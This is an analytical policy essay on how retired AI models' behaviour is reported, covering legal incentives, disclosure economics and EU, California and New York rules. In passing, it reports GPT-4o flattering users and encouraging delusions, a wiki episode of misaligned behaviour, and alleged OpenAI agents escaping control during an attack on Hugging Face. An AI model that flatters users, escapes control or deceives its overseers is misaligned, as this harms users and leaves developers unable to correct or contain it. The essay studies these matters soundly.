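Outsiders normally have no access to the logs, so their main source of new evidence is the model itself. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) of OpenAI tested a way to gather this evidence using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT's models. They had five of OpenAI's newer models write a new final answer to about 100,000 of these conversations. The rates of misbehaviour in the new answers were, on average, within about a factor of three of the rates in real use. For six kinds of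 misbehaviour linked to longer tasks with tools, the errors were roughly 37 times larger than for the rest, probably because WildChat contains few such tasks.

This method is useful to researchers without private data, although only OpenAI could check its accuracy against real conversations. The method also requires a working model. Once a developer retires a model from every service, outsiders cannot use it to estimate how often a behaviour occurred in use, repeat a published safety test, or check whether the answers in a lawsuit were typical. They also cannot compare it with its successor unless someone saved its answers.

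Researchers could preserve some of this evidence by running a fixed set of public conversations through a model before its retirement and storing the answers. Anyone could later search those answers for harms that nobody had considered at the time. Anthropic's 60 days' notice would probably be long enough, but the companies' terms could prevent it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language that could cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. An academic group would be a less obvious target than a rival company, but it would still need to know before the model's last day that it had permission.

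## Why developers seldom report on retired models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have explained why it publishes no full account of how its retired models behaved. OpenAI came closest when it said of the German wiki episode that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. The other likely reasons are partly or wholly inferred from developers' costs and incentives.

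| Possible reason | What supports it |
|---|---|
| No agreed standard | Documented: OpenAI said this about the wiki episode |
| No duty to publish | The lack of a general duty is documented; its effect on developers is inferred |
| Staff and computing capacity move to the next model | Anthropic cites capacity as a reason for retiring models; the effect on reporting is inferred |
| No sales benefit once a model is gone | Inferred |
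| Fear of supplying evidence to plaintiffs | Inferred |
| Competitors could use the data | Researchers have raised it; its effect on developers is inferred |
| Privacy | Documented as an obstacle to sharing logs; inferred as a reason for publishing nothing |
| Fear of instructing misusers | Researchers have raised it; its effect on developers is inferred |

### Cost, sales and secrecy

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) states that organisations providing or deploying AI systems rarely have to disclose the risks to people. Companies tend to leave optional work until last, especially when it might embarrass them.

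Anthropic says that it currently has to retire old models to make room for new ones. Staff time is presumably limited too, since the people who know an old model best are likely to be working on its successor. But measuring a model's behaviour seems feasible, since OpenAI has already done it for several released models. Searching old records for harms that nobody tracked at the time may take much more work. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI has said that its review of agents' activity logs will take months.

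A system card can help sell a new model, but a retrospective describes a model the developer no longer sells. At best, a retrospective might reassure customers about the successor, and a frank one could worry them. If OpenAI published how often GPT-4o encouraged delusions, readers would want the same figure for GPT-5.

Rivals would also get much of the benefit of a full account of GPT-4o's flattery, while OpenAI would do the work and face the embarrassment. Competitors might learn from usage figures where to look for customers. This is a better reason to withhold figures for a current model than for one retired a year ago, and a developer could give broad ranges.

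Privacy is a good reason not to publish people's conversations, but developers could still publish rates. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures drawn from users' conversations without identifying anyone. Developers also fear helping people misuse models, because a trick that defeated an old model's safeguards may work on its successor, or on the same model where another company still sells it. A developer could leave out the trick and still report how often people used it.

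Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist precise rules on disclosing changes to their models, because these rules would bring compliance costs, expose developers to more audits and reduce their freedom to make changes silently. They also caution that a lack of public disclosure is not evidence of misconduct. A company might have a thorough internal review that nobody outside has seen.

### What a lawsuit can obtain

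The fear of lawsuits is harder to assess, because it depends on what American courts let plaintiffs obtain and what they let juries see. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. These demands must be proportionate to the case, but can cover e-mails, test results and chat logs. Plaintiffs may therefore still be able to obtain documents that a company chose not to publish.

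Two protections limit discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so a failure rate doesn't become privileged because an engineer e-mailed it to a lawyer. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared because of litigation, but a court can order a company to hand over factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent.

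A report that a developer writes on every model it retires would probably fit neither protection well. A confidential review that the developer's lawyers commission after a death would be more likely to qualify. Publishing that review would generally give up the protection, so keeping it private is legally safer.

Getting a document in discovery doesn't guarantee that a jury will see it. The defence lawyers Robert Hanlon and Richard Mirra stress this distinction in a 2006 survey for the Trucking Law Committee of DRI, a lawyers' association. Work-product protection concerns discovery, while Federal Rule of Evidence 407 governs what a party may use as evidence.

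### Rule 407 and a company's own analysis

Rule 407 bars a plaintiff from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made that injury less likely. A court may still admit the measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes the point, proving that a precaution was feasible.

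One reason for the rule is that a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault. An English court rejected the idea in 1869 that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The other reason, which the rule's drafters found more persuasive, is that companies might put off repairs if plaintiffs could use them as admissions of fault.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o could count as such a measure in a case about someone harmed beforehand. Courts disagree about whether the rule covers a company's own findings, such as an analysis explaining the withdrawal.

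The highest court in Massachusetts excluded a bus company's accident investigation from evidence in *Martel* (1988). It reasoned that a company has to find the cause of an accident before it can prevent another, and that admitting the findings would discourage companies from looking. Alaska's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *City of Bethel v. Peters* (2004), about a fall in a shower at a city-owned centre for older people. It excluded evidence of the safety bars the city installed afterwards but admitted the city's findings on the cause. The court argued that the rule excluding later safety measures covers only those that would have helped if taken earlier, and that nobody can investigate an accident before it happens.

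The result can depend on whether a state or federal court hears the case. In *Hochen v. Bobst Group, Inc* (Collings, 2000), a suit over an exploding press, the judge admitted a report by the manufacturer's representative and the findings of its technicians, but excluded evidence of the technicians' repairs. The manufacturer had relied on *Martel*, a state case, but the federal court in Massachusetts had to follow federal precedent.

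Other judges treat parts of the same document differently. An Illinois court barred a transit company's opinions and conclusions about an accident but allowed the facts its investigation had uncovered. In *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that the rule did not bar most of a root-cause report, but it treated separately the recommendations that the company had later carried out. In Arkansas, by contrast, federal judge Marshall excluded a company's safety alert and its post-accident investigation.

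California matters most for GPT-4o. The Trucking Law Committee survey lists the California Supreme Court's *Fox v. Kramer* (2000) among the decisions that protect a company's actions but not its findings. The federal appeals court that covers California has excluded an internal investigation from evidence. But in *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu* (2019), a U.S. District Court in the same circuit refused to exclude a fire department's report on a death in the line of duty. OpenAI's lawyers therefore could not safely promise that a candid report would stay out of court.

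A routine retirement report would probably get less legal protection than an accident investigation, because no particular injury prompted it. Bexis (2022), a blogger on drug and device litigation, quotes a ruling that admitted an outside audit of a manufacturer as evidence. The company had commissioned the audit because it believed it had a communication problem with its regulator, not to fix the defect the plaintiff complained of.

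A legal duty to write the report might weaken the protection further. In *Billy D. Olivier versus Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2022), a case about a man who tripped on an offshore platform, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana refused to exclude Exxon's investigation from evidence. She noted that federal regulations had required the investigation and that an investigation does not by itself make an accident less likely. She also cited an earlier appeals ruling that the exclusion is "particularly inappropriate" for safety measures an authority was going to require anyway. Lawmakers who want candid reports may therefore have to decide how plaintiffs can use them.

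Companies can also ask a judge to exclude relevant evidence if its risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. One judge excluded a trucking company's finding that an accident was "preventable" because the company's standard was stricter than the legal test for negligence. OpenAI could make the same argument about a finding that a model had behaved worse than expected, because such a finding does not necessarily mean that the company was careless.

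Overall, the law protects a repair more reliably than it protects an explanation of why the repair was needed. This may help explain why OpenAI's notice withdrawing GPT-4o didn't mention harm, although no public document shows that legal advice shaped the notice.

### Does silence protect the company?

Staying silent protects a developer less than it might hope. If someone sues, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand the company's internal records even if it has published nothing. If those records show that staff knew about a danger, the lawyers may use the company's public silence against it. Deleting the logs is the surest way to stay ignorant of a danger, but it is also risky. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the New York Times and other news organisations have asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed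 for two years that it had tools to search their content. These are allegations, but they show that a dispute over records can itself become a legal threat.

A company can still benefit from not reporting, for three reasons. First, discovery can begin only after somebody sues, and a public report might alert people who had never connected their injury with the model. Second, discovery produces raw records, which plaintiffs must pay experts to turn into a rate, whereas a report would give them the rate directly. Third, courts often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential during a case, so other victims and the press may never see what one plaintiff obtains.

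Most of the legal protection comes from not doing the analysis, because a company can't be made to hand over a failure rate it never calculated. But it also can't use that rate to answer a claim that failures were common, and a jury may wonder why it never checked. If the model behaved well, a careful report could be the company's best defence.

### Why buyers don't force the information out

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that buyers who understand a seller's incentives should treat silence as bad news. By their argument, companies shouldn't need a legal duty to disclose.

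Suppose five AI developers know how much harm their models cause, and the averages are $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 per customer. Buyers know these five figures but not which developer each belongs to. If all five developers stay silent, buyers assume the average, $30, for each. The two safest developers can do better by publishing their figures. The average of the remaining three is $40, so the developer at $30 also publishes. The average of the last two is $45, so the developer at $40 publishes too. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers can infer that its figure is $50. Economists call this process unravelling.

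Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early if some sellers don't have the information and buyers can't tell which ones. Suppose five more developers have never studied their models, which also cause $30 of harm on average. Now silence could mean ignorance or bad news. The developers at $10, $20 and $30 still publish. The five that don't know and the two at $40 and $50 stay silent, and their average is (5 × $30 + $40 + $50) / 7, or about $34.

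| Actual harm per customer | What buyers assume if every developer knows its figure | What buyers assume if half do not know |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $40 | $40 | $34 |
| $50 | $50 | $34 |
| Unknown, $30 on average | No such developers | $34 |

The two worst developers gain by not reporting what they found, since buyers can't tell them from developers that never looked. The developers that never looked lose a little because buyers suspect them of hiding something.

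A duty to publish seems the obvious remedy, but Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that it can discourage companies from learning about the risks in the first place. Suppose a developer earns $60 per customer minus whatever harm buyers expect. If it studies its model and can hide a bad result, it earns about $34.30 on average. If it doesn't study the model, it earns about $25.70. The study is therefore worth up to $8.60 per customer. (The example stays consistent if studying costs half of the developers less than that and the other half more.)

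If the law makes developers publish whatever they find, buyers no longer suspect a silent developer of hiding bad news. They assume the average harm of $30, and the developer earns $30. A developer that studies its model must publish good and bad results alike, so it also earns $30 on average and gains nothing from the study. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, information keeps some value under a duty to publish because a company can adjust its price to the risk, but always less than when the company may stay silent.

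Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose gives buyers the bad news that companies would otherwise hide, but companies do more research and publish more good news when disclosure is voluntary. If the government could perfectly regulate what companies must find out, it should also require them to publish their findings, but regulators seldom know enough to do this. American rules, for instance, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one.

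The effect also depends on who pays for harm. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care. Companies in the model take enough care to avoid liability, so customers bear the harm and the conclusions stay the same. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to consider the risk when they buy, so a duty to disclose doesn't change what they buy. The company still has a reason to learn about the risk because it pays for the harm. Sometimes customers can also protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with food. If they lose compensation when they fail to do so, the company even has a reason to publish bad news.

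### How well the models fit AI

Dye's assumption fits AI developers fairly well. Outsiders can't see what a company has measured, and *Deviant Machines* describes several recent cases in which developers' own monitoring or first searches missed part of what happened. A developer that reports no problem may not know of one. But this excuse weakens as measurement improves. OpenAI has shown that it can calculate how often several released GPT-5 models misbehaved in ChatGPT, so readers can reasonably suspect that it knows more about those models than it has published.

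All these disclosure models assume that buyers notice a company's silence and respond to it, but most people who use a chatbot have probably never looked for a safety report. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a company can prove its figure is true, perhaps through an independent body, but outsiders can't yet even confirm that the model a developer serves is the one it tested. Without proof, a developer with a good record gains less by publishing it, because one with a bad record can make the same claim.

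The biggest difference is that a retired model is no longer on sale. Unravelling works because companies that stay silent lose customers, and a retired model has no customers to lose. Its record can affect sales only if buyers judge newer models by it. Many people harmed by AI were also never customers. Someone cheated by a fraudster who used a chatbot, for example, can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription.

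Polinsky and Shavell's warning about research applies mainly to optional studies. Developers already monitor their models to find attackers, fix faults and plan the next version. A duty to publish would probably not make them stop, but it might make them less willing to investigate a vague worry that a model was bad for lonely people. Requiring certain measurements as well as publication would reduce that problem, although developers would still have a reason not to investigate anything else.

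### Pressure to publish

Concern for their reputation can lead developers to disclose problems, but mostly after outsiders have found them. OpenAI promised its disclosure framework only after researchers had exposed the wiki episode. Employees can also reveal problems, as the unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal about GPT-4o did. The prospect of leaks gives a company some reason to publish its own account first, but it may also make managers more careful about what staff write down.

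Business customers have more power than individual users because they can ask for safety records before signing a contract. They probably care most about the model they are buying, so their reason to ask for its predecessor's record would be to check whether the developer's predictions are reliable. Insurers might ask for similar records when pricing cover, but this is an inference, and no public example of an insurer doing so has come to light.

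A developer that sells shares to the American public has stronger obligations. It must regularly disclose its material risks, the ones a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and it can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, so reporting to investors can change how companies behave.

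Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 AI incidents for which the companies involved had made filings before and after. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either beforehand or in its next regular filing. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

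AI models did most of the classification, although their results closely matched those of human checkers on samples. The researchers counted a general warning about the right type of risk as disclosure, which favored the companies. Even when they counted a warning about any AI harm, 26% of the incidents had none.

Investors would mainly want to know what a retired model could still cost the company. Lawsuits over GPT-4o might be large enough to matter to them, and a listed company would then have to describe that risk. It could do so without saying how often the model had encouraged a delusion. A harm that never led to a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers might not appear in the filings.

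## What the law requires after release and at retirement

Securities law covers a model's record only if that record could cost investors money. AI laws in Europe and several American states cover more, but they mostly require developers to produce documents when they release a model and when something goes badly wrong. A developer may never have to report on the use of a model that does a little harm to many people and is then withdrawn from sale.

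### Europe's rules for the largest models

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the products that companies build with AI. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

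Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must assess and reduce these risks. It must also keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act counts an event as a serious incident if an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

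- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is therefore enough, if the model contributed to it.

A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter gives a developer two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death, in addition to the five-day and fifteen-day deadlines that came up in the dispute over the German wiki. The first report can be short. The developer then updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final version within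 60 days after that.

These incident reports should include any related patterns that the developer found while monitoring the model, such as near misses. Small harms can enter the official record this way, but only if a serious one happens first.

The code's Model Report is more promising. When a developer releases a model, it gives the AI Office this report to explain which systemic risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. The developer must then monitor the model in use and update the report if it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds, for instance because people use the model in new ways. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if it is about to release a more capable one, or if the model is about as safe as another it has already assessed.

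An honest update would cover much of what a post-deployment safety report would, but it is written mainly for the AI Office. The developer has to publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out commercially sensitive material. The six-monthly updates are also required only for models that are on the market and among the developer's most capable. A company that releases a stronger model every few months may have to submit few updates for any one model, and it doesn't have to submit a final one when it withdraws the model.

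Signatories must keep a model's records even after they retire it. They must keep their main safety documents for ten years after they put the model on the market, and their incident records for at least five years. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand such documents, test models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would let the Commission ask how a retired model had behaved, but it can ask in private, so outsiders may not learn whether it has.

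Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into line with the Act, so they can also avoid complying by retiring an older model before then. OpenAI is due to end API access to GPT-4o before the deadline. The case of Claude Opus 3 is less clear because the model is still available in Anthropic's chat service.

### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

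Article 72 of the same Act seems closer to what a retrospective would need. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. High-risk systems include software used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

The monitoring duty in Article 72 applies to the AI system, not the model inside it. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants would have to monitor that tool, even if it runs on someone else's general-purpose model. The model's developer would have no such duty for an ordinary chatbot. The two companies might exchange data, but the record produced under Article 72 would cover the hiring software, not a model such as GPT-4o.

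The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems have little practical effect yet because a 2026 amending law, known as the Omnibus, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Providers will then have to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, usually within 15 days, and keep their technical documentation for ten years.

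The rules for these systems cover withdrawal in two places. A provider that withdraws a system because it breaks the rules must tell its customers, and if the system is dangerous, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Providers must also register most listed high-risk systems in a largely public EU database, where one entry in a form records whether the system is still on the market. This entry is probably the closest the Act comes to a public report on a retirement.

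### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the most developed American law on large models. It took effect at the start of 2026 and covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the European one. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have extra duties.

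When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures, so developers mainly have to explain whether and how they manage the risk.

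SB 53 defines release fairly precisely. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. That wording would cover a launch to a few dozen companies, which is the point in dispute over Claude Mythos. However, it could still be disputed whether an early partner was using a model or testing it.

The law is vaguer about changes after release. A developer must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but a large developer sets out in its own safety framework how it decides whether a change qualifies. Abraham and Bucknall find the same weakness in AI governance frameworks generally, which often use words such as "material" or "substantial" without clear criteria for when a developer must disclose a change or repeat its tests. They also point out that most such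 rules are about changes to the model's weights, while many changes are made elsewhere, such as in the filters or standing instructions. Even if OpenAI had judged its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be a substantial modification under a law like this, the new report would have covered catastrophic risk and not flattery.

### What California counts as an incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

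- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

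A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Most of the harm alleged in the lawsuits over GPT-4o would probably fall outside all four headings. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal person is not clearly out of its developer's control, and one death is far short of 50. The same death could be a serious incident under the European definition. This difference in scope probably matters more than the difference in deadlines.

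Even the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 does not clearly fit the list, because nobody is known to have died or been injured. It would have had to count as harm from a catastrophic risk, or as deception that materially increased such a risk. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued that September, led to a study of whether incident reporting should expand to cover loss of control, which suggests that state officials also saw a gap. His advisers have since recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, but these are only proposals.

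When California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its first page. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and that, by the company's own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has not been found liable. If the allegation is right, it also shows a problem with SB 53's deadline. The 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report it.

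OpenAI has made some commitments of its own. It published the disclosure framework it had promised after the wiki episode on 16 September, and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The framework is about AI systems that go rogue, which is a different problem from a model that follows its instructions and gives mediocre medical advice.

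### Who sees what California collects

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records act, so the public sees very little of them. Officials can pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider trade secrets and security. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. These summaries are also confidential.

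From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information combined and anonymised. The summary could show whether critical incidents are becoming more common across the industry, but it would be nearly useless for studying one model, since readers could not tell whose incidents they were. The state's own files may not always identify the model either. The law requires the reporting form to cover four things: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The model's name isn't on the list, although a sensible description would normally include it.

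Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. This discretion is understandable because a popular chatbot might attract many complaints, but users are often the first to notice a problem.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that publishes nothing about a retired model has made no such statement. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue.

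SB 53 requires little record-keeping. If a developer redacts part of a published document, for example to protect a trade secret, it must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require anyone to keep conversation logs or monitoring data, so a developer could comply fully and still have no data for calculating a field rate.

SB 53 does not require a report when a developer retires a model, but some of its duties still apply after retirement. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, and developers must report critical incidents that involve any of their frontier models, with no exception for retired ones. If someone stole the weights of a retired frontier model and people were hurt as a result, its developer would still have to tell the state. This matters for companies that keep old weights, as Anthropic plans to.

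### Auditors and companion chatbots

Two California laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 create a system for auditing AI companies, but they don't require any developer to hire an auditor. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires people who audit AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state. The registry is due to open in 2027, and working without registration becomes illegal in 2029. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher status, as independent verification organisations, if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks.

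An audit report under AB 1405 must cover the audit's scope and results, the fixes for any shortcomings, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and the limits of what the auditor could check. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Such a report on a model about to retire would be a valuable record, signed by an outsider. But the laws regulate how auditors work, and leave the company to decide whether to commission an audit and what to have audited. Verification organisations must report to the state each year on their methods, funding and governance, but they needn't describe what they found in any model.

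SB 813 gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from a model, whether the company had an audit is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. Lawyers aren't yet sure what that means in practice. The provision could encourage a company to commission an audit early in a model's life, when most lawsuits are still to come. The incentive for a final audit is weaker, because by then the auditor is more likely to find something that helps the plaintiffs.

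Auditors may also lack independence. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they want to keep working with, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. AB 1405 is meant to limit this problem by barring auditors from checking their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who was in charge of the matter at the company within the previous twelve months.

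California's rules on companion chatbots come closer to requiring public data on harm in use. SB 243, from 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. As enacted, it requires their operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must post the data online. The laws on frontier models don't require any such count of what happened to users. But referrals are a safeguard, so counting them doesn't directly measure harm, and a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that operators got better at detecting it. Operators also report by calendar year and don't have to separate one model from another.

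A newer law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. These audits cover children's safety rather than a model's whole record.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state, but the deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish a yearly report. The shorter deadline helps officials respond to an emergency. It does less for anyone who wants to know how a model performed over a year, because developers still report only events that qualify as incidents.

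Illinois's SB 315 takes a different approach by requiring audits from 2028. An outside auditor could in principle ask how a company followed up on the predictions in its system cards, but an audit of the company's safety practices would not be a history of any one model.

There is no comparable federal law. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. Mondaq describes the vision they endorsed there as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. A company that ignored the accord would break no law. Reuters reported in November that some members of Congress had proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, but Congress has not passed it. These audits would mainly help to show whether a model could be stolen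 or misused, and would probably miss most harm to ordinary users.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to manage risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Like the European code, it gives government information about models in use but does not require developers to publish a history of each model.

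The table sets out the three regimes with the most detailed duties after release.

| | EU, models with systemic risk | EU, high-risk systems | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring or credit | Developers of frontier models |
| What triggers a report | Release; a serious incident; a safety case that no longer holds; six months passing, for top models | A serious incident | Release or substantial modification; a critical safety incident |
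| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days | Usually 15 days, less for the worst cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Who receives it | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | National market surveillance authorities | Office of Emergency Services |
| What the public sees | Sometimes a summary | A database entry for most listed systems | The release report; an anonymised yearly summary of incidents may reach it |
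| How long records last | 10 years for main documents, at least 5 for incidents | 10 years for technical documents | 5 years, for redacted passages only |
| At withdrawal | No final report | Change of status in the database; notices if the system broke the rules | No duty |

### A model that does many small harms

Suppose a large developer releases a chatbot model on 1 September 2026 and retires it 14 months later, on 1 November 2027. It trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and sells it in Europe, California and New York. Forty million people use it. The model gives slightly overconfident advice about money and medicine, and one user in ten loses about $500 by following it. Some others take the wrong dose of a medicine and feel ill for a day or two. Nobody dies or needs hospital treatment, and no single case is bad enough to make the news.

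The losses come to $2 billion, twice California's threshold for a catastrophe, but they don't count as one for two reasons. They come from four million separate decisions rather than a single incident, and the model didn't help to build a weapon, commit a crime or escape anyone's control. A lawyer could argue that one flaw in the model was a single incident, but the second reason would still apply.

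The next table shows what the developer would have to write under each regime.

| Regime | What the developer must write | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and the code | A Model Report at release; an update if the harm undermines its risk assessment, and possibly one or two routine updates | AI Office; perhaps a summary for the public |
| EU, Article 72 | Nothing, since the duties start after the model has gone | Nobody |
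| California, SB 53 | A transparency report at release | Anyone |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing, unless it chooses to have an audit | The auditor and the developer, and others if the developer shares it |
| California, SB 243 | A yearly count of crisis referrals, if the product counts as a companion chatbot | Anyone |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework for the company | Anyone |
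| Illinois, SB 315 | No audit, since audits start in 2028 | Nobody |
| White House accord | Nothing that anyone can enforce | Nobody |

Only the European code might require the developer to write about the harm itself, and that depends on whether many small losses add up to a systemic risk. The Act's definition supports counting them, since it covers effects that spread at scale and doesn't require a single disaster. But the code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Overconfident advice doesn't really fit any of these. The code also calls for developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, but the developer first judges what counts and could reasonably exclude a day of nausea. The AI Office could disagree if it knew about the problem.

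A later release date would change less than expected. If the developer released the same model in 2029, Article 72 would be in force, but it would apply to the chatbot only if someone had built it into a high-risk product. Illinois auditors might notice that the company had ignored many complaints, but they could still reasonably conclude that its procedures for catastrophic risk were in good order.

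### Is there any duty to report at the end?

SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a safety report when it retires a model. Its publication duties apply only when the developer releases or modifies a model or changes its safety framework. The European code does not require a retirement report either, and it lets routine updates lapse once a model leaves the market. New York's duties likewise centre on the safety framework and on incidents.

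The outcome in Illinois is harder to predict because much will depend on what auditors examine and how much of their work becomes public. Even there, a mandatory audit of the company would not provide a public account of each model it retires.

The law does impose some requirements after a model's release. European regulators can obtain much of the necessary information, and they can ask for some of it years after a model has been retired. If a developer learned in 2028 that a model it withdrew in 2027 had contributed to a death in France, the European duty to report serious incidents would arguably still apply, since neither the Act nor the code makes an exception for retired models. But the developer would first have to find out about the incident, and neither European nor Californian law requires it to keep searching the logs of a model that nobody can use any more.

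## Follow-up reporting on drugs, medical devices, cars and aircraft

Regulators of drugs, medical devices, cars and aircraft receive far more information about products in use than AI regulators do. In many countries, manufacturers must assess a new drug's record every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. None of the four industries routinely produces a final report when a product is withdrawn, but the duty to report often continues after sales end.

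| System | What triggers a report | Author | Main reader | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, periodic report | The calendar | The company | Drug regulators | New warnings, restrictions or withdrawal |
| Drugs, required study | A question the regulator wants answered | The company | Drug regulators | The same |
| Medical devices, periodic report | The calendar, depending on risk | The manufacturer | A certification body and the authorities | Corrective action or loss of a certificate |
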